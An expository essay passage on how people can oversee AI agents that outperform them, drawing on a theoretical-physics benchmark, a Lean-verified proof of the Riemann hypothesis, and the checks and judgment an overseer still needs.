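So far, the overseer could in principle have done the task as well as the AI, but in some fields that is no longer true. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics research. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. With access to the web, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

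The researchers initially thought Astra had made several more mistakes. When they reviewed these with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected those errors, Astra's answer was right in every case. An overseer who rejected every answer that differed from her own would have rejected correct answers to these physics problems.

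The further ahead the AI is, the more likely a disagreement comes from the overseer's mistake. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a weaker agent, solved 34 of the problems, and Astra solved all of those too. If an overseer exactly as good as Gemini had checked Astra's answers against her own, she would have disagreed with it on 15 or 16 problems, and Astra would have been right on 15 of them.

Disagreement is still useful. The researchers found the errors in the reference solutions because the answers differed and the experts understood the calculations well enough to find out why. Someone with less knowledge could only have chosen which side to trust. The method can also miss mistakes that the AI and the expert both make, since nobody has a reason to look again when their answers match.

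Some of the agents' errors were easier to spot than the calculations were to do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 once used starting data from a related paper instead of the data in the problem. Gemini and another agent applied formulas for five dimensions to a problem in four. A reviewer could notice either error by comparing the solution with the question, even if she couldn't finish the calculation herself. She would still need to know enough physics to see that the number of dimensions mattered.

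In mathematics, a computer can take over even more of the checking. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities, which maintain Lean and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct the next day after several independent checks, so no person has to follow every step to know that it is correct.

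People still have to judge what a proof accepted by Lean, a proof-checking program, actually proves. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, says that the points where a particular function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Suppose someone mistakenly wrote a version that covered only a region already known to contain no such points. Lean would accept a proof of that statement, but the proof would show nothing new. To rule this out, mathematicians have to read the statement and its definitions and confirm that the proof assumes nothing extra. That is far less work than checking the proof, but it requires a real understanding of the problem.

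Most work has no equivalent of Lean. No program can certify that the analyst's report treats a one-off charge correctly, because the right treatment depends on what her manager wants to decide. Even the physics problems needed human judgment. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues discovered that two of their questions did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they had to accept more than one answer.

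### What the overseer still has to know

An overseer of highly capable AI therefore needs to say exactly what she wants and recognise when the AI has answered a different question, even if it calculates faster and more accurately than she does. For the analyst, that means knowing what belongs in a profit margin and why her manager wants it.

She also has to find a check that doesn't depend on the assistant's description of its work, such as comparing its totals with the audited accounts. When the results disagree, she needs to understand enough to trace the difference or know whom to ask. And she has to know which mistakes would do serious harm, so she can spend her limited time on those and hold back the report if necessary.

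None of this requires her to keep practising every step the assistant can do, but she probably can't learn this kind of judgment entirely from reading finished work. Someone who has never separated price from volume may not realise that there are two correct ways to do it, and so may not ask which one the assistant used. How much practice the judgment takes is unknown, and it may be much less than people need to do the whole task well.

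Physicists already face a similar problem in training beginners. Chandra and colleagues say that some of their problems would until recently have made good first projects for new researchers, who could learn the methods and also obtain an original result. Now that an agent can produce the result for a few dollars, they think such problems are suitable only if everyone understands that the purpose is to work through them. They also report, from experience and conversations rather than measurements, that current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a better one when the first turns out to be too hard. If they are right, new physicists will have to learn to choose good problems even though the exercises that used to train them are no longer needed to produce original results.
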